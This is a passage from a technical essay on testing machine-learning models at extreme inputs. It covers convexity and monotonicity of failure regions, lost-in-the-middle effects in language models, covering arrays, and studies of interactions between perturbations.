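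Another condition does without directions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. For two inputs x and y, the mixtures are

λx + (1 − λ)y, with λ between 0 and 1,

which make up the straight line from one to the other. If the set of inputs on which the model passes is convex, the model passes on every mixture of passed inputs, and so on their entire convex hull. (Some methods assume instead that the failure region is convex, which supports different conclusions.)

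With one variable, a convex pass set is a single interval. This is a weaker requirement than failure in a single known direction, so it fits speaking speed as well as noise. With several variables, convexity and monotonicity each allow cases that the other rules out. Suppose the transcriber fails exactly when noise is above 70 decibels and speed is also above 180 words per minute. Its failures are monotonic, but its pass set is not convex. It passes at 85 decibels and 180 words per minute and at 70 decibels and 240 words per minute, but fails halfway between, at 77.5 decibels and 210 words per minute.

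Either condition is enough if a tester runs every corner. Under each, when all variables but one are fixed, the passing levels of the remaining variable form an unbroken interval. If a model passes at the four corners of a two-variable box, it passes at both ends of the bottom edge and therefore all along it. The same is true of the top edge. Every vertical line across the box then has passing inputs at both ends, so the model passes on the whole line. With more variables, the same reasoning extends from edges to faces and from faces to the interior.

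If more noise always harms the transcriber, and speed and clip length each have an unbroken passing interval whatever the values of the other variables, then passing at four corners guarantees passing throughout the box. These corners combine 85 decibels with the slowest or fastest speech and the shortest or longest clip. None of the six conditions in the company's suite is a corner, because each holds two variables at their medians. Even if the pass set were convex, passing all six would guarantee passing only within a diamond-shaped solid with one sixth of the box's volume. With d variables, the fraction is 1/d!. The solid would contain a larger share of the clips than of the volume, since most clips lie near the medians.

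Convexity also depends on the scale. Halfway between 2 seconds and 40 minutes is about 20 minutes on a linear scale and 69 seconds on a logarithmic one. A pass set could be convex on one scale and not on the other, but changing the scale doesn't affect monotonicity.

### A three-unit network that fails in the middle

Neural networks need not satisfy either condition. A common building block is the function relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input and three such units:

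t(x) = relu(x + 1) − 2 relu(x) + relu(x − 1).

| x | relu(x + 1) | −2 relu(x) | relu(x − 1) | t(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the right output is always 0 and anything above 0.5 counts as a failure. The network passes at inputs −2 and 2 but fails everywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Its output starts to rise at −1, where the first unit switches on. It starts to fall at 0, where the second unit switches on with a larger negative weight, and levels off at input 1.

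The failure can be as narrow as one likes. Replacing x with 100x shrinks it from a width of 1 to a width of 0.01. Nor does testing more corners help when there are more variables. With d inputs, the network

relu(t(x₁) + … + t(x_d) − (d − 1))

gives 1 when every input is 0, and gives 0 as soon as any one input is at or beyond 1 or −1. For 20 inputs this takes 61 units. The network passes at all of the million or so corners of the box from −2 to 2 and fails at the centre.

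*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) proves that each class occupies a convex region in the space of inputs to a classifier's last layer, which might seem to support the inference that a model that passes at both ends also passes in the middle. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum of the last layer's inputs plus, in some networks, a constant, so comparing two classes' scores divides the space with a flat boundary. A class's region is the part of the space on its side of all these boundaries, so it is convex.

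The last layer, however, receives numbers that earlier layers have transformed, and the internal representation of a mixture of two inputs is generally not a mixture of their representations. In the three-unit network, the units give (0, 0, 0) for x = −2 and (3, 2, 1) for x = 2. The point halfway between these is (1.5, 1, 0.5), which would produce an output of 0. But the input halfway between −2 and 2 is x = 0, for which the units give (1, 0, 0) and the output is 1.

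Convexity holds only partly in the space of inputs. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) took all the ship images in a test set that a network had classified correctly and examined the straight line between each pair. The network classified every point as a ship on 89 percent of the lines. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) similarly concluded that a class forms one connected region but not a convex one. A connected region does not guarantee that the inputs on the straight line between two passed inputs also pass, because the path that stays inside the region may have to bend around a failure.

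These results probably overstate the practical problem. An image halfway between two photographs is a double exposure, which few users would ever send, whereas a recording with a noise level halfway between two others is ordinary.

### The middle of a long context

The best-known example of a system that passes at both ends of a range and fails in the middle comes from language models. The passage a model needs can be anywhere in its context, which is the text it receives with a request. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 questions, each given with 20 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, was as follows:

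| Place of the answering passage | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (percent) | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |

With a pass mark of 60 percent, the model would pass at both ends and fail at all three places in between. In the 10th and 15th places, it did worse than with no passages, when it answered 56.1 percent correctly from memory.

Other models behaved differently. Claude-1.3's accuracy stayed between 55.9 and 60.1 percent. The two larger Llama-2 models did better when the information was at the start or end of the context, while the smallest did better only when it was at the end. In *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), models often did better on information in the middle of a long context than at its start. In those cases, a tester who tried both ends would have found the weak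 spot. The literature review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) also says the effect varies with the model, the length of the context and the task.

Recent models show much smaller differences on this kind of task. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also placed one useful document among 20, with 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst of five positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. Averaged over the four languages, the gap was 2.2 points for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for DeepSeek-V4. Most models still did better when the document was at the ends than in the middle. Two DeepSeek models gave more uniform results when they reasoned at length before answering.

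A gap of two points is only ten questions out of 500, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The improvement since 2023 is also hard to measure because the tests differ. Li and colleagues surrounded the useful document with randomly chosen ones, while Liu and colleagues mostly used passages that closely matched the question. When Liu and colleagues tried random passages, all their models scored higher but still did worse when the useful document was in the middle.

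*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the surrounding text greatly affects how well models solve a problem in the middle of a long context. Zhang and colleagues placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of other text, using 50 problems for each condition. When the other text was similar problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 percent at the end of the longest context and 8 percent in the middle. At that length, three of four newer models scored within 4 points of their end scores when the problem was in the middle, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 32 points lower. When the other problems had no solutions, all four newer models scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle than at the end, depending on the model and the length.

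Three of those four models reasoned before answering, so reasoning doesn't always remove the effect. The results may differ from Li and colleagues' because of the task. When a maths problem is surrounded by other unanswered problems, a model can solve the wrong one. Among the five older models, 76 percent of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22 percent when it was at the end. When the other text was unrelated prose, these five models did about equally well in both positions at 8,000 tokens.

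Zhang and colleagues did not place problems at the start of the context, so their results don't show whether models would have passed at both ends. But the results do show that a model can score well at one end and fail almost completely in the middle, and Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least one interior position. The longest context was also not always the hardest. When unanswered problems surrounded the test problem, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32 points at 8,000 tokens, 16 at 32,000 and 18 at 64,000. The difference between 32 and 16 points is eight problems out of 50, so chance may account for part of it.

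*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the weak middle. It analyzes transformers, the type of network behind these models, and finds that the middle of the context has the least influence on the output even before training, and that the dip deepens in the first 100 training steps. The paper presents the effect as inevitable in deep transformers. That seems too strong as a prediction about accuracy, since Li and colleagues' tests found gaps of only a few points, but the analysis does give testers a reason to suspect the middle in advance.

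### Noise, rotation and difficulty

For many other variables, average performance does fall as conditions get harder. In *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (2024), researchers distorted images of handwritten digits in twelve ways, at ten levels each. Average accuracy fell from 97.6 percent at level 1 to 48.8 percent at level 10, though it rose slightly at level 2 for snow and for impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. This is weaker evidence of monotonic failure than it appears, because the researchers had adjusted the settings by trial and error so that accuracy would fall as the level increased.

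A falling average can also hide individual inputs on which a model does better. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, in models that answer questions about images, stronger corruption did more damage to answers that had been right on the clean image but moved some wrong answers towards the right one. The paper attributes these shifts to instability rather than real improvement. Even so, if a model fails on a clean image and passes on a blurred version, its failure on that image is not monotonic.

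The highest value on a scale is not always the hardest. Image networks do worst on objects turned 90 degrees from their usual pose, whatever the axis of rotation, according to *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024). A tester who measured rotation from 0 to 180 degrees and tried only the two ends would miss the worst case. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percent lower on unusual poses than on usual ones, depending on the network.

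Difficulty is a particularly risky variable because people usually set its levels. The results in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) are close to what premise 3 requires. On questions about chains of personal relations, the average accuracy of five models fell from 93.0 percent at complexity 3 to 88.2, 86.0 and 82.4 percent at the next three levels. Four of the models became less accurate at every step. The accuracy of the fifth, a distilled DeepSeek model, rose from 91.9 to 95.0 percent before falling.

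In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), nearly all models did best on legal questions of medium complexity and worst on those of high complexity. But the two tasks with the lowest scores were labeled easy: naming the judge who decided a case (0.24) and stating whether a legal rule exists (0.28). Because the hard questions tested reasoning and the easy ones tested exact recall, passing the hard questions doesn't show that a model can answer the easy ones, and the tester needs to include both.

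The same thing can happen when a model changes its method partway along the scale. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on problems in Swahili rose from 4.5 percent at low difficulty to 35.7 percent at medium difficulty. Between those levels, the model almost entirely stopped thinking and answering in Swahili. The researchers suggest that it solved more problems by switching to a language it handled better. With a pass mark of 30 percent, it would pass the medium problems and fail the easy ones.

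### Errors beside typical inputs

In all these examples, a tester could find the failure by trying more levels of one variable. With hundreds of variables, failures can also lie very close to typical inputs, in directions that no tester would think to vary. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a task simple enough to analyse exactly. A network has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point lies on.

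Gilmer and colleagues' network, trained on 50 million points, classified 20 million random test points without an error. They then found errors by starting from random points and moving each one along its sphere in whatever direction made the network do worse. On the inner sphere, the errors were on average 0.18 away from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

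No point on the inner sphere is more extreme than another by Mahalanobis distance, so a tester who used that measure would have no reason to try one before the rest. Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors on such a sphere can't stay far from typical points. If μ is the share of the sphere that a model gets wrong and n is the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

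Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share μ in the upper tail of a normal distribution. For an error rate of 1 percent and 500 dimensions this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. The bound holds even if all the errors sit together in a cap around one pole. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so a cap that holds 1 percent of it has to reach nearly that far.

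The spheres are artificial, and Gilmer and colleagues' search found no errors when they used fewer than 100 dimensions. The errors are also so rare that ordinary use would almost never produce one, so they matter most when someone, such as an attacker, is looking for them. For extreme-case testing, the result shows that a highly accurate model's remaining errors can lie away from the edges of the data.

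### Checking or enforcing the shape

A tester could check for monotonicity instead of assuming it. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) does this for predictions. It defines a model as weakly monotone in a variable if raising that variable alone never lowers the prediction. In one of its examples, a loan model violates this by offering a high loan to someone whose current contract has run for 9 units of time, but only a medium loan to the same person at 10.

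Their method looks for such pairs in a model whose workings the tester can't see. It trains a decision tree to imitate the model, translates the tree into logical formulas, and uses a solver to find two inputs that violate monotonicity in the tree. It then tests the pair on the real model. If none of the pairs collected so far violates monotonicity there, the method adds them and the real model's outputs to the training data, trains a better tree, and searches again.

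Sharma and Wehrheim applied it to 90 models, made by training nine learning algorithms on ten datasets. It found violations in 68 of them, compared with 58 and 42 for two methods that rely more on random testing. Those two methods also found violations in nine models that it had missed, so at least 77 of the 90 were not monotone. The other 13 may have violations too, because an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a model is monotone. One algorithm, LightGBM, had an option that should have guaranteed monotone models, but two of its ten models still had violations.

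A monotone model can still have failures that are not monotonic. Suppose the right rule is to grant a loan at incomes of 50,000 dollars and above, but the model grants it from 40,000. Both rules are monotone, and the model is right at the lowest and highest incomes but wrong between 40,000 and 50,000, in the middle of the range. Premise 3 requires the errors to be monotonic. To check this, the tester needs the right answers as well as the model's outputs, and must look for an input on which the model fails and a more extreme one on which it passes.

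Building monotone models therefore helps only with certain requirements, such as keeping the output within a fixed limit. If a dosing model's recommendation never falls as body weight rises, and the rule is never to recommend more than 10 mg, a pass at the highest body weight covers all lower ones. One way to build such a model is to use relu units and allow no negative network weights, which would exclude the three-unit network with its weight of −2. But this also prevents the model from representing any correct relationship that rises and then falls.

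Another approach is to learn the shape of the failure region from test results. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) did this for simulated control systems and a network router. They ran some tests, trained fast approximations to predict the results of others, and derived readable rules from the outcomes. One rule predicted failure when three classes of network traffic together exceeded 75 percent of their maximum. Another predicted that an aircraft would not reach its altitude in time if the pilot kept the nose down and the throttle low for the first 300 seconds.

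Both rules describe monotonic failures, and domain knowledge supported them. The failure models learned with the study's best method were right about 83 percent of inputs on average. They caught 88 percent of the failures, and 72 percent of the failures they predicted were real. A tester could use rules like these to identify the harmful directions and so choose which corners to test. But the rules can't show that no other failures exist, because they would miss a narrow failure, like that of the three-unit network, if no test hit it.

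### Random tests of the interior

The remaining option is to make no assumption about shape and test random inputs from inside the range. If the model fails on a share p of those inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 tests, this chance equals 5 percent when

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

After 300 passes and no failures, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. In general, the limit after n passes and no failures is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 passes without a failure.

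The transcriber company already uses 300 clips, 50 for each of its six conditions. If it instead drew 300 clips at random from its log and judged each one separately, and the model passed on all of them, it could bound the failure rate without assuming monotonicity or convexity. The sample would have to reflect how often each kind of clip occurs in use, because clips spread evenly over the box would bound the share of the box on which the model fails, which can be very different from the share of users' clips on which it fails.

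A one percent failure rate over a million clips is still 10,000 failures in three months. Random tests can easily miss a rarer problem. If the three-unit network fails on an interval of width 0.01 in a range of length 4, 300 uniformly random tests have a 47 percent chance of all missing it. Even the 20 million passes in Gilmer and colleagues' experiment only put the error rate below about 1.5 in ten million, and their search still found errors near typical points.

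Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, measured how many test runs it takes to find rare failures. They trained a simulated car to brake for an obstacle on a road with a patch of varying friction. Random testing took an average of 30,298 runs to find each of ten failures, about twice the 15,000 runs used for training. At that failure rate, a tester who stopped after 300 random runs would have a 99 percent chance of seeing no failures. Two guided searches, which learned from failures during training, needed an average of 24 and 6 runs. They are far better at finding failures that resemble earlier ones, but a guided search that finds nothing doesn't bound the failure rate, because its tests are not random draws from normal use. A tester using only random tests would need about 90,000 passes in a row to show that the car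 fails less than once in 30,000 runs.

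## Separable failure: testing variables one at a time or together

Premise 4 is that failures are separable, or that the suite covers the interactions. A failure is separable if one variable causes it regardless of the values of the others, and it is an interaction if it occurs only when two or more variables take particular values. The transcriber company's six conditions can find separable failures, but none of them combines two extremes.

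### Noisy and fast speech

Suppose the transcriber gets these percentages of words wrong on clips of median length:

| | 150 words per minute | 240 words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50 decibels | 3 | 7 |
| 85 decibels | 8 | 12 |

The company's limit is 10 percent, so the transcriber fails only when speech is both noisy and fast. The suite tests noisy speech at the median speed and fast speech at the median noise level. Both tests pass, so the company doesn't see the failure.

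This failure can occur even when the effects of noise and speed simply add up. Noise adds 5 points to the error rate, speed adds 4, and the two together add 9, so the error rates show no statistical interaction. The interaction appears only in the pass/fail results, because the error rate stays under the pass mark with either condition alone and exceeds it with both. The company could have predicted the failure by also testing clips that were typical on every variable and adding the two increases to their error rate (3 + 5 + 4 = 12 percent), but it recorded only that each condition passed. If noise and speed made each other's effects worse, the combined error rate might be 30 percent instead, and the company could find that out only by testing them together.

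Testing one variable at a time is enough when every failure is separable, meaning that each failing input has at least one variable at a level that makes the model fail regardless of the other variables. If the model passes at 85 decibels with every other variable at its median, 85 decibels is not such a level. Any combination of levels that have each passed in this way must therefore pass too. If each variable's passing levels also form a single interval, the company's six conditions cover the whole box of measured ranges, far more than they cover under convexity alone.

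With 20 variables at ten levels each, testing one variable at a time takes 181 tests (one of the typical input and nine more for each variable), while testing every combination takes 10^20. But the 181 tests provide almost no information about interactions, because at most one variable differs from its typical level in each test.

### Separable failures and monotonic failures

A failure is separable if one variable is enough to cause it, and monotonic if it persists at more extreme levels. A model's failures can have either property without the other. The table below shows which suites would find each of four possible faults in the transcriber. Two of the suites add an extra noise level of 65 decibels.

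| The model fails when | Six single extremes | Single levels, with 65 dB added | All eight corners | All pairs of levels, with 65 dB added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise is above 80 dB | found | found | found | found |
| noise is above 80 dB and speed above 200 | missed | missed | found | found |
| noise is between 60 and 70 dB | missed | found | missed | found |
| noise is between 60 and 70 dB and speed above 200 | missed | missed | missed | found |

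The fault in the second row is monotonic in both variables but occurs only when both are high, so testing both at their high extremes together finds it, but testing one extreme at a time doesn't.

The last fault appears only when one variable is high and the other is in the middle of its range. The noise filter might damage clips between 60 and 70 decibels so slightly that the transcriber still works at ordinary speeds but fails when people talk fast. Every corner has noise at 30 or 85 decibels, so the model passes all eight. To find this fault, the tester has to combine fast speech with a noise level between 60 and 70 decibels.

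### Covering arrays

Combinatorial testing tries levels of different variables together without trying every combination. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it for ordinary software. The procedure has six steps.

1. The tester lists the variables and chooses a few levels of each, cutting a continuous variable such as noise into intervals and picking one level to stand for each interval.
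2. The tester rules out combinations that can't occur, such as text that is both subscript and superscript.
3. The tester chooses a number t. A suite has t-way coverage if, for any t of the variables, every possible combination of their levels appears in at least one test.
4. A program generates a covering array, which is a table with one row per test and one column per variable that achieves this coverage in few rows.
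5. The tester runs each row and compares the output with the right answer.
6. If a row fails, the tester lists the combinations in it and crosses out those that also appear in passing rows. The cause should be among the rest, provided that the system always gives the same output for the same input.

For the transcriber's three variables, each at its low or high end, four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Noise | Speed | Length |
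|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | low |
| 2 | low | high | high |
| 3 | high | low | high |
| 4 | high | high | low |

Any two columns contain low-low, low-high, high-low and high-high. Testing all the corners would take eight tests, so the reduction is small here, but it grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten two-level variables have 1,024 combinations, but six tests cover every pair of levels for any two variables. In the array below, H marks a high level and a dot marks a low one.

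| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 2 | H | H | H | H | H | H | · | · | · | · |
| 3 | H | H | H | · | · | · | H | H | H | · |
| 4 | H | · | · | H | H | · | H | H | · | H |
| 5 | · | H | · | H | · | H | H | · | H | H |
| 6 | · | · | H | · | H | H | · | H | H | H |

Test 1 covers every pair of low levels. Each of the ten variables is high in three of the last five tests, and no two variables share the same three. This uses all ten ways to choose three tests from five. Any two sets of three from five tests must overlap, so any two variables are high together at least once. Because the sets differ, each variable is also high at least once while the other is low.

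Covering every combination of levels for any three of ten two-level variables takes 13 tests, according to the 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues. For n variables with v levels each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination for any t variables grows in proportion to vᵗ log n. Adding variables therefore adds few tests, whereas raising t by one multiplies the number by roughly v.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that an existing tool covered all pairs of values for 20 variables at ten levels each in 180 tests. Varying the same variables one at a time takes 181 tests. But a failure is easier to trace in a one-at-a-time test, because only one variable has changed. A failing all-pairs test contains 190 pairs, any of which could be responsible.

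### What t-way coverage guarantees

Suppose each failure is triggered by particular levels of at most t variables, regardless of the other variables' levels. A test suite with t-way coverage then triggers each failure at least once, so a model that passes every test has no failures at any combination of the chosen levels.

A suite can cover a pair of values and still miss a fault if the condition "whatever the other variables do" doesn't hold. In the four-test array for the transcriber, only test 4 combines noise with fast speech, and its clip lasts 2 seconds. If the app sends very short clips to a separate model that handles them well, test 4 passes even though the main model fails on every longer clip that is noisy and fast. The suite misses this fault because it depends on clip length as well as noise and speed. The 2010 guide gives an example in code, where an earlier condition returns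 an answer before the program can reach the faulty line.

Testing all pairs also leaves many larger combinations untested. Ten two-level variables have 960 three-way combinations of levels. Each test contains 120 of them, so six tests cover at most 720 and leave at least a quarter untested. The guarantee also doesn't extend to levels between the chosen ones. A covering array built from lows and highs consists entirely of corners, so it can't find the transcriber's fault between 60 and 70 decibels, whatever the value of t.

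The strictest choice is to set t equal to the number of variables, as Stefani and colleagues in effect did for the variables they kept in the collision-avoidance system. A lower t requires fewer tests, but the tester then needs a reason to believe that failures involve no more than t variables.

### How many variables trigger software failures

For ordinary software, NIST researchers looked for that reason in records of past failures. In a 2004 study, Kuhn and colleagues analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system under development and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. They compared the results with earlier counts for recalled medical devices, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. The 2010 guide added network security software. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of variables.

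| Variables | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In these records, testing one variable at a time could have found between 17 and 68 percent of the failures. One famous separable failure was the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose horizontal velocity was greater than Ariane 4's and caused a number conversion in the software to fail. Testing pairs of variables could have found between 62 and 97 percent of the recorded failures, and none needed more than six variables. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page last updated in 2024, still gives a range of one to six variables. It recommends testing all four-way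 to six-way combinations for strong assurance, but says there is no guarantee of finding every defect.

Only 109 of 342 medical-device recall records gave enough detail to count the conditions behind the failure, and the undocumented failures may have been the more complicated ones. A failure that needs particular values of eight variables at once would also be rare, so it would seldom appear in any record. The 2010 guide suggests that testing and use remove the simple failures first and leave those that need more variables. But the 2004 study found no clear sign of this, since failures in its two groups of fielded products needed fewer conditions than those in systems under development.

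### From written code to learned models

The 2010 guide offers a possible explanation for the low numbers. A program's branches, such as "if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300", determine which code runs, and few depend on many variables. Among 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74 percent involved one variable and 98 percent involved at most three. A mistake in a branch affects only inputs that reach it, so a few variables are often enough to trigger the failure. The explanation is incomplete, because most of the recorded failures needed more variables than the branches would suggest.

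A neural network has no such branches to count. Each unit adds up contributions from many inputs, and small contributions can together push the total past a threshold. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1 percent on typical inputs, and each of ten variables adds 1 percentage point when it is high. If the limit is 10 percent, the model fails only when all ten are high and the error rate reaches 11 percent. No test in the six-test array has more than six variables high, so the error rate never exceeds 7 percent and every test passes. Testing the corner with all ten high would reveal the failure, so a tester who knows the harmful directions should add that corner to any covering array.

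The NIST finding therefore gives little reason to expect that failures of learned models involve six variables or fewer. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) calls covering arrays a good fit for testing neural networks that detect objects, because the number of combinations is so large. That makes a small test suite desirable but doesn't show that it will find the failures. The paper also notes that a fault may need more than t variables, and that testers typically combine covering arrays with random sampling. Random draws from real use include interactions of every size, in proportion to how often they occur.

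Images and recordings also do not come with a short list of variables to test. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) addresses this with CIT4DNN, a method for generating test inputs. It first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the input from them. The numbers can correspond to recognisable features, such as the slant and stroke thickness of a handwritten digit. CIT4DNN then divides each number's range into intervals that hold equal shares of the data, builds a covering array over the intervals, and turns each row back into an image.

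CIT4DNN can also concentrate on rare inputs. In an example with two learned features, it places every test between the circles that contain 97 and 99 percent of the distribution. If the features follow independent standard normal distributions, these circles have radii of about 2.6 and 3.0 standard deviations. The tests are therefore extreme by Mahalanobis distance, and the covering array spreads them over different combinations of feature values. If a row of the array gives a point outside this ring, CIT4DNN moves it onto the ring.

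Dola reports that CIT4DNN achieves full coverage by her measure and is cost-effective compared with other ways of generating tests. The measure covers combinations of features that the autoencoder learned, so the method can't make up for a feature missing from the training data. It also doesn't establish how many features a failure involves.

### Predicting combined effects from pairs

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), presented at the software-engineering conference ICSE, measured whether test results under one or two perturbations (changes to the input, such as blur or fog) predict results under three or four. It argues that standard robustness benchmarks treat each perturbation as an "atomic unit", so testers can't examine how perturbations interact. For example, a lane-detection model might cope with fog alone and motion blur alone but fail when both are present.

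In one study, researchers tested five models. Three classified images (handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, respectively), one detected objects in driving scenes, and one judged whether two written questions meant the same thing. For each model, they chose four perturbations, each with six levels from 0 (none) to 5. Three perturbations therefore give 6³ = 216 combinations. One is the unchanged input, 15 involve a single perturbation, 75 involve two and 125 involve all three.

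If perturbations act independently, the proportions of correct answers multiply. In an example from the paper, a model is right on 90 percent of inputs under one perturbation, 80 percent under another and 70 percent under a third. It should then be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent under the first two together, and 50.4 percent under all three. With a pass mark of 70 percent, the model would pass under each perturbation alone and under the first two together, but fall well below the mark under all three. The tester can check whether the perturbations act independently by comparing measured results for pairs with these products.

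Since perturbations often aren't independent, Arif and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the results for up to two perturbations. They used it to predict the results for three and four, then checked the predictions by running every combination. They report an aggregate error of less than 7 percent and say the method needs 60 to 80 percent fewer runs of the tested model. For the small photographs and the question pairs, every prediction in the three-perturbation experiment was within 5 percentage points. Predictions for the digits and traffic signs were less accurate.

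This is encouraging evidence that most of the loss in average accuracy comes from single perturbations and pairs. The predictions were less reliable for severe combinations, which matter most in extreme-case testing. Among the 27 combinations with all three perturbations at level 3 or above, the error in predicted average accuracy reached 10.9 points for one of the models. With an error that large, a model predicted to score 85 percent could actually score 74. Arif and colleagues report that more than 90 percent of the errors over all 216 combinations were within 10 points, but the forest had trained on 91 of those combinations. If all the larger errors fell on the other 125, up to 17 percent of the new predictions could have been off by more than 10 points. Arif and colleagues recommend running some three-perturbation tests when a tester suspects interactions that tests of pairs don't reveal.

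### Requests that pass every single change

Average accuracy can also look stable while particular inputs fail. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tracked how four models answered each of 1,500 questions about images under every combination of a set of image and wording changes. They altered each image in five ways, including blur and noise, and each question in five ways, including typing errors and the character mix-ups that text-scanning software makes. Each change had four strengths, so every question had 20 altered images, 20 altered wordings and 400 combinations of the two.

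Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. It failed 28.7 percent of these under at least one combination of an image change and a wording change. The newer Qwen3-VL failed 25.8 percent of 658 such questions. These failures are interactions in the strict sense, since the model had answered correctly when each change was made alone. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the question contained scanning errors, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made.

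Each model failed only about 0.5 percent of the combined tests, so an average over all 400 combinations would have shown almost nothing wrong. When Wan and Wang reran the failing tests, about 90 percent failed again, while fewer than 1 percent of comparable passing tests failed on the rerun. They also reviewed 71 failures by hand and judged 57 of them valid, so grading mistakes account for some of the failures but probably not most.

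Testing the extremes together helped but still missed many of these questions. There are 25 ways to pair an image change with a text change when both are at full strength. Among questions that also passed all 25, 14.1 percent still failed on some other combination for Qwen2.5-VL, and 11.4 percent for Qwen3-VL. This resembles the transcriber fault that testing every corner misses, but may have a different cause. Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a typing error at strength 3 could fall in a different word than at strength 4, and a brightness change could darken the image at one strength and lighten it at the next. Some of the missed failures may therefore depend on which word changed rather than on a middle level of damage.

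Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests for each question. A question is affected if it passed every change made alone but failed some combination of changes. The table gives the percentage of affected questions that each method found.

| Choice of 25 combined tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43 | 44 |
| Covering array for all pairs | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest changes first | 65 | 68 |
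| Combinations that other models failed most often | 80 | 80 |

The covering arrays used four variables: the type and strength of the image change, and the type and strength of the text change. Covering all pairs of values ensures that blur and typing errors occur together at least once, but not at every combination of strengths, and many failures depended on all four values. If the tester treats the altered image and the altered wording as two variables with 20 levels each, covering all pairs requires testing all 400 combinations. A claim to have covered all pairs therefore means little unless the tester also says how they divided the input into variables.

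Starting with the strongest changes worked best among the methods that needed no earlier results, which supports using extremes to find faults. Ordering the tests by results from other models worked better still, even on images that were not used to choose the order. The four models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the proportions may differ for larger ones. Collecting results from other models from scratch would take hundreds of thousands of model runs, so this method best suits a developer that already has complete results for earlier models and is about to test a replacement.

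## What a passed boundary says about the probability of failure

A tester can try to show that failures are improbable, rather than that a model passes everywhere in a range. Designers of ships and offshore platforms have the most developed method for doing this with tests on the boundary of a measured distribution. They draw a closed curve, called the environmental contour, around most of the sea conditions they expect at a site, and check that the structure survives the conditions on the curve. If the set of conditions that would make the structure fail has a suitable shape, passing this check limits the probability of failure.

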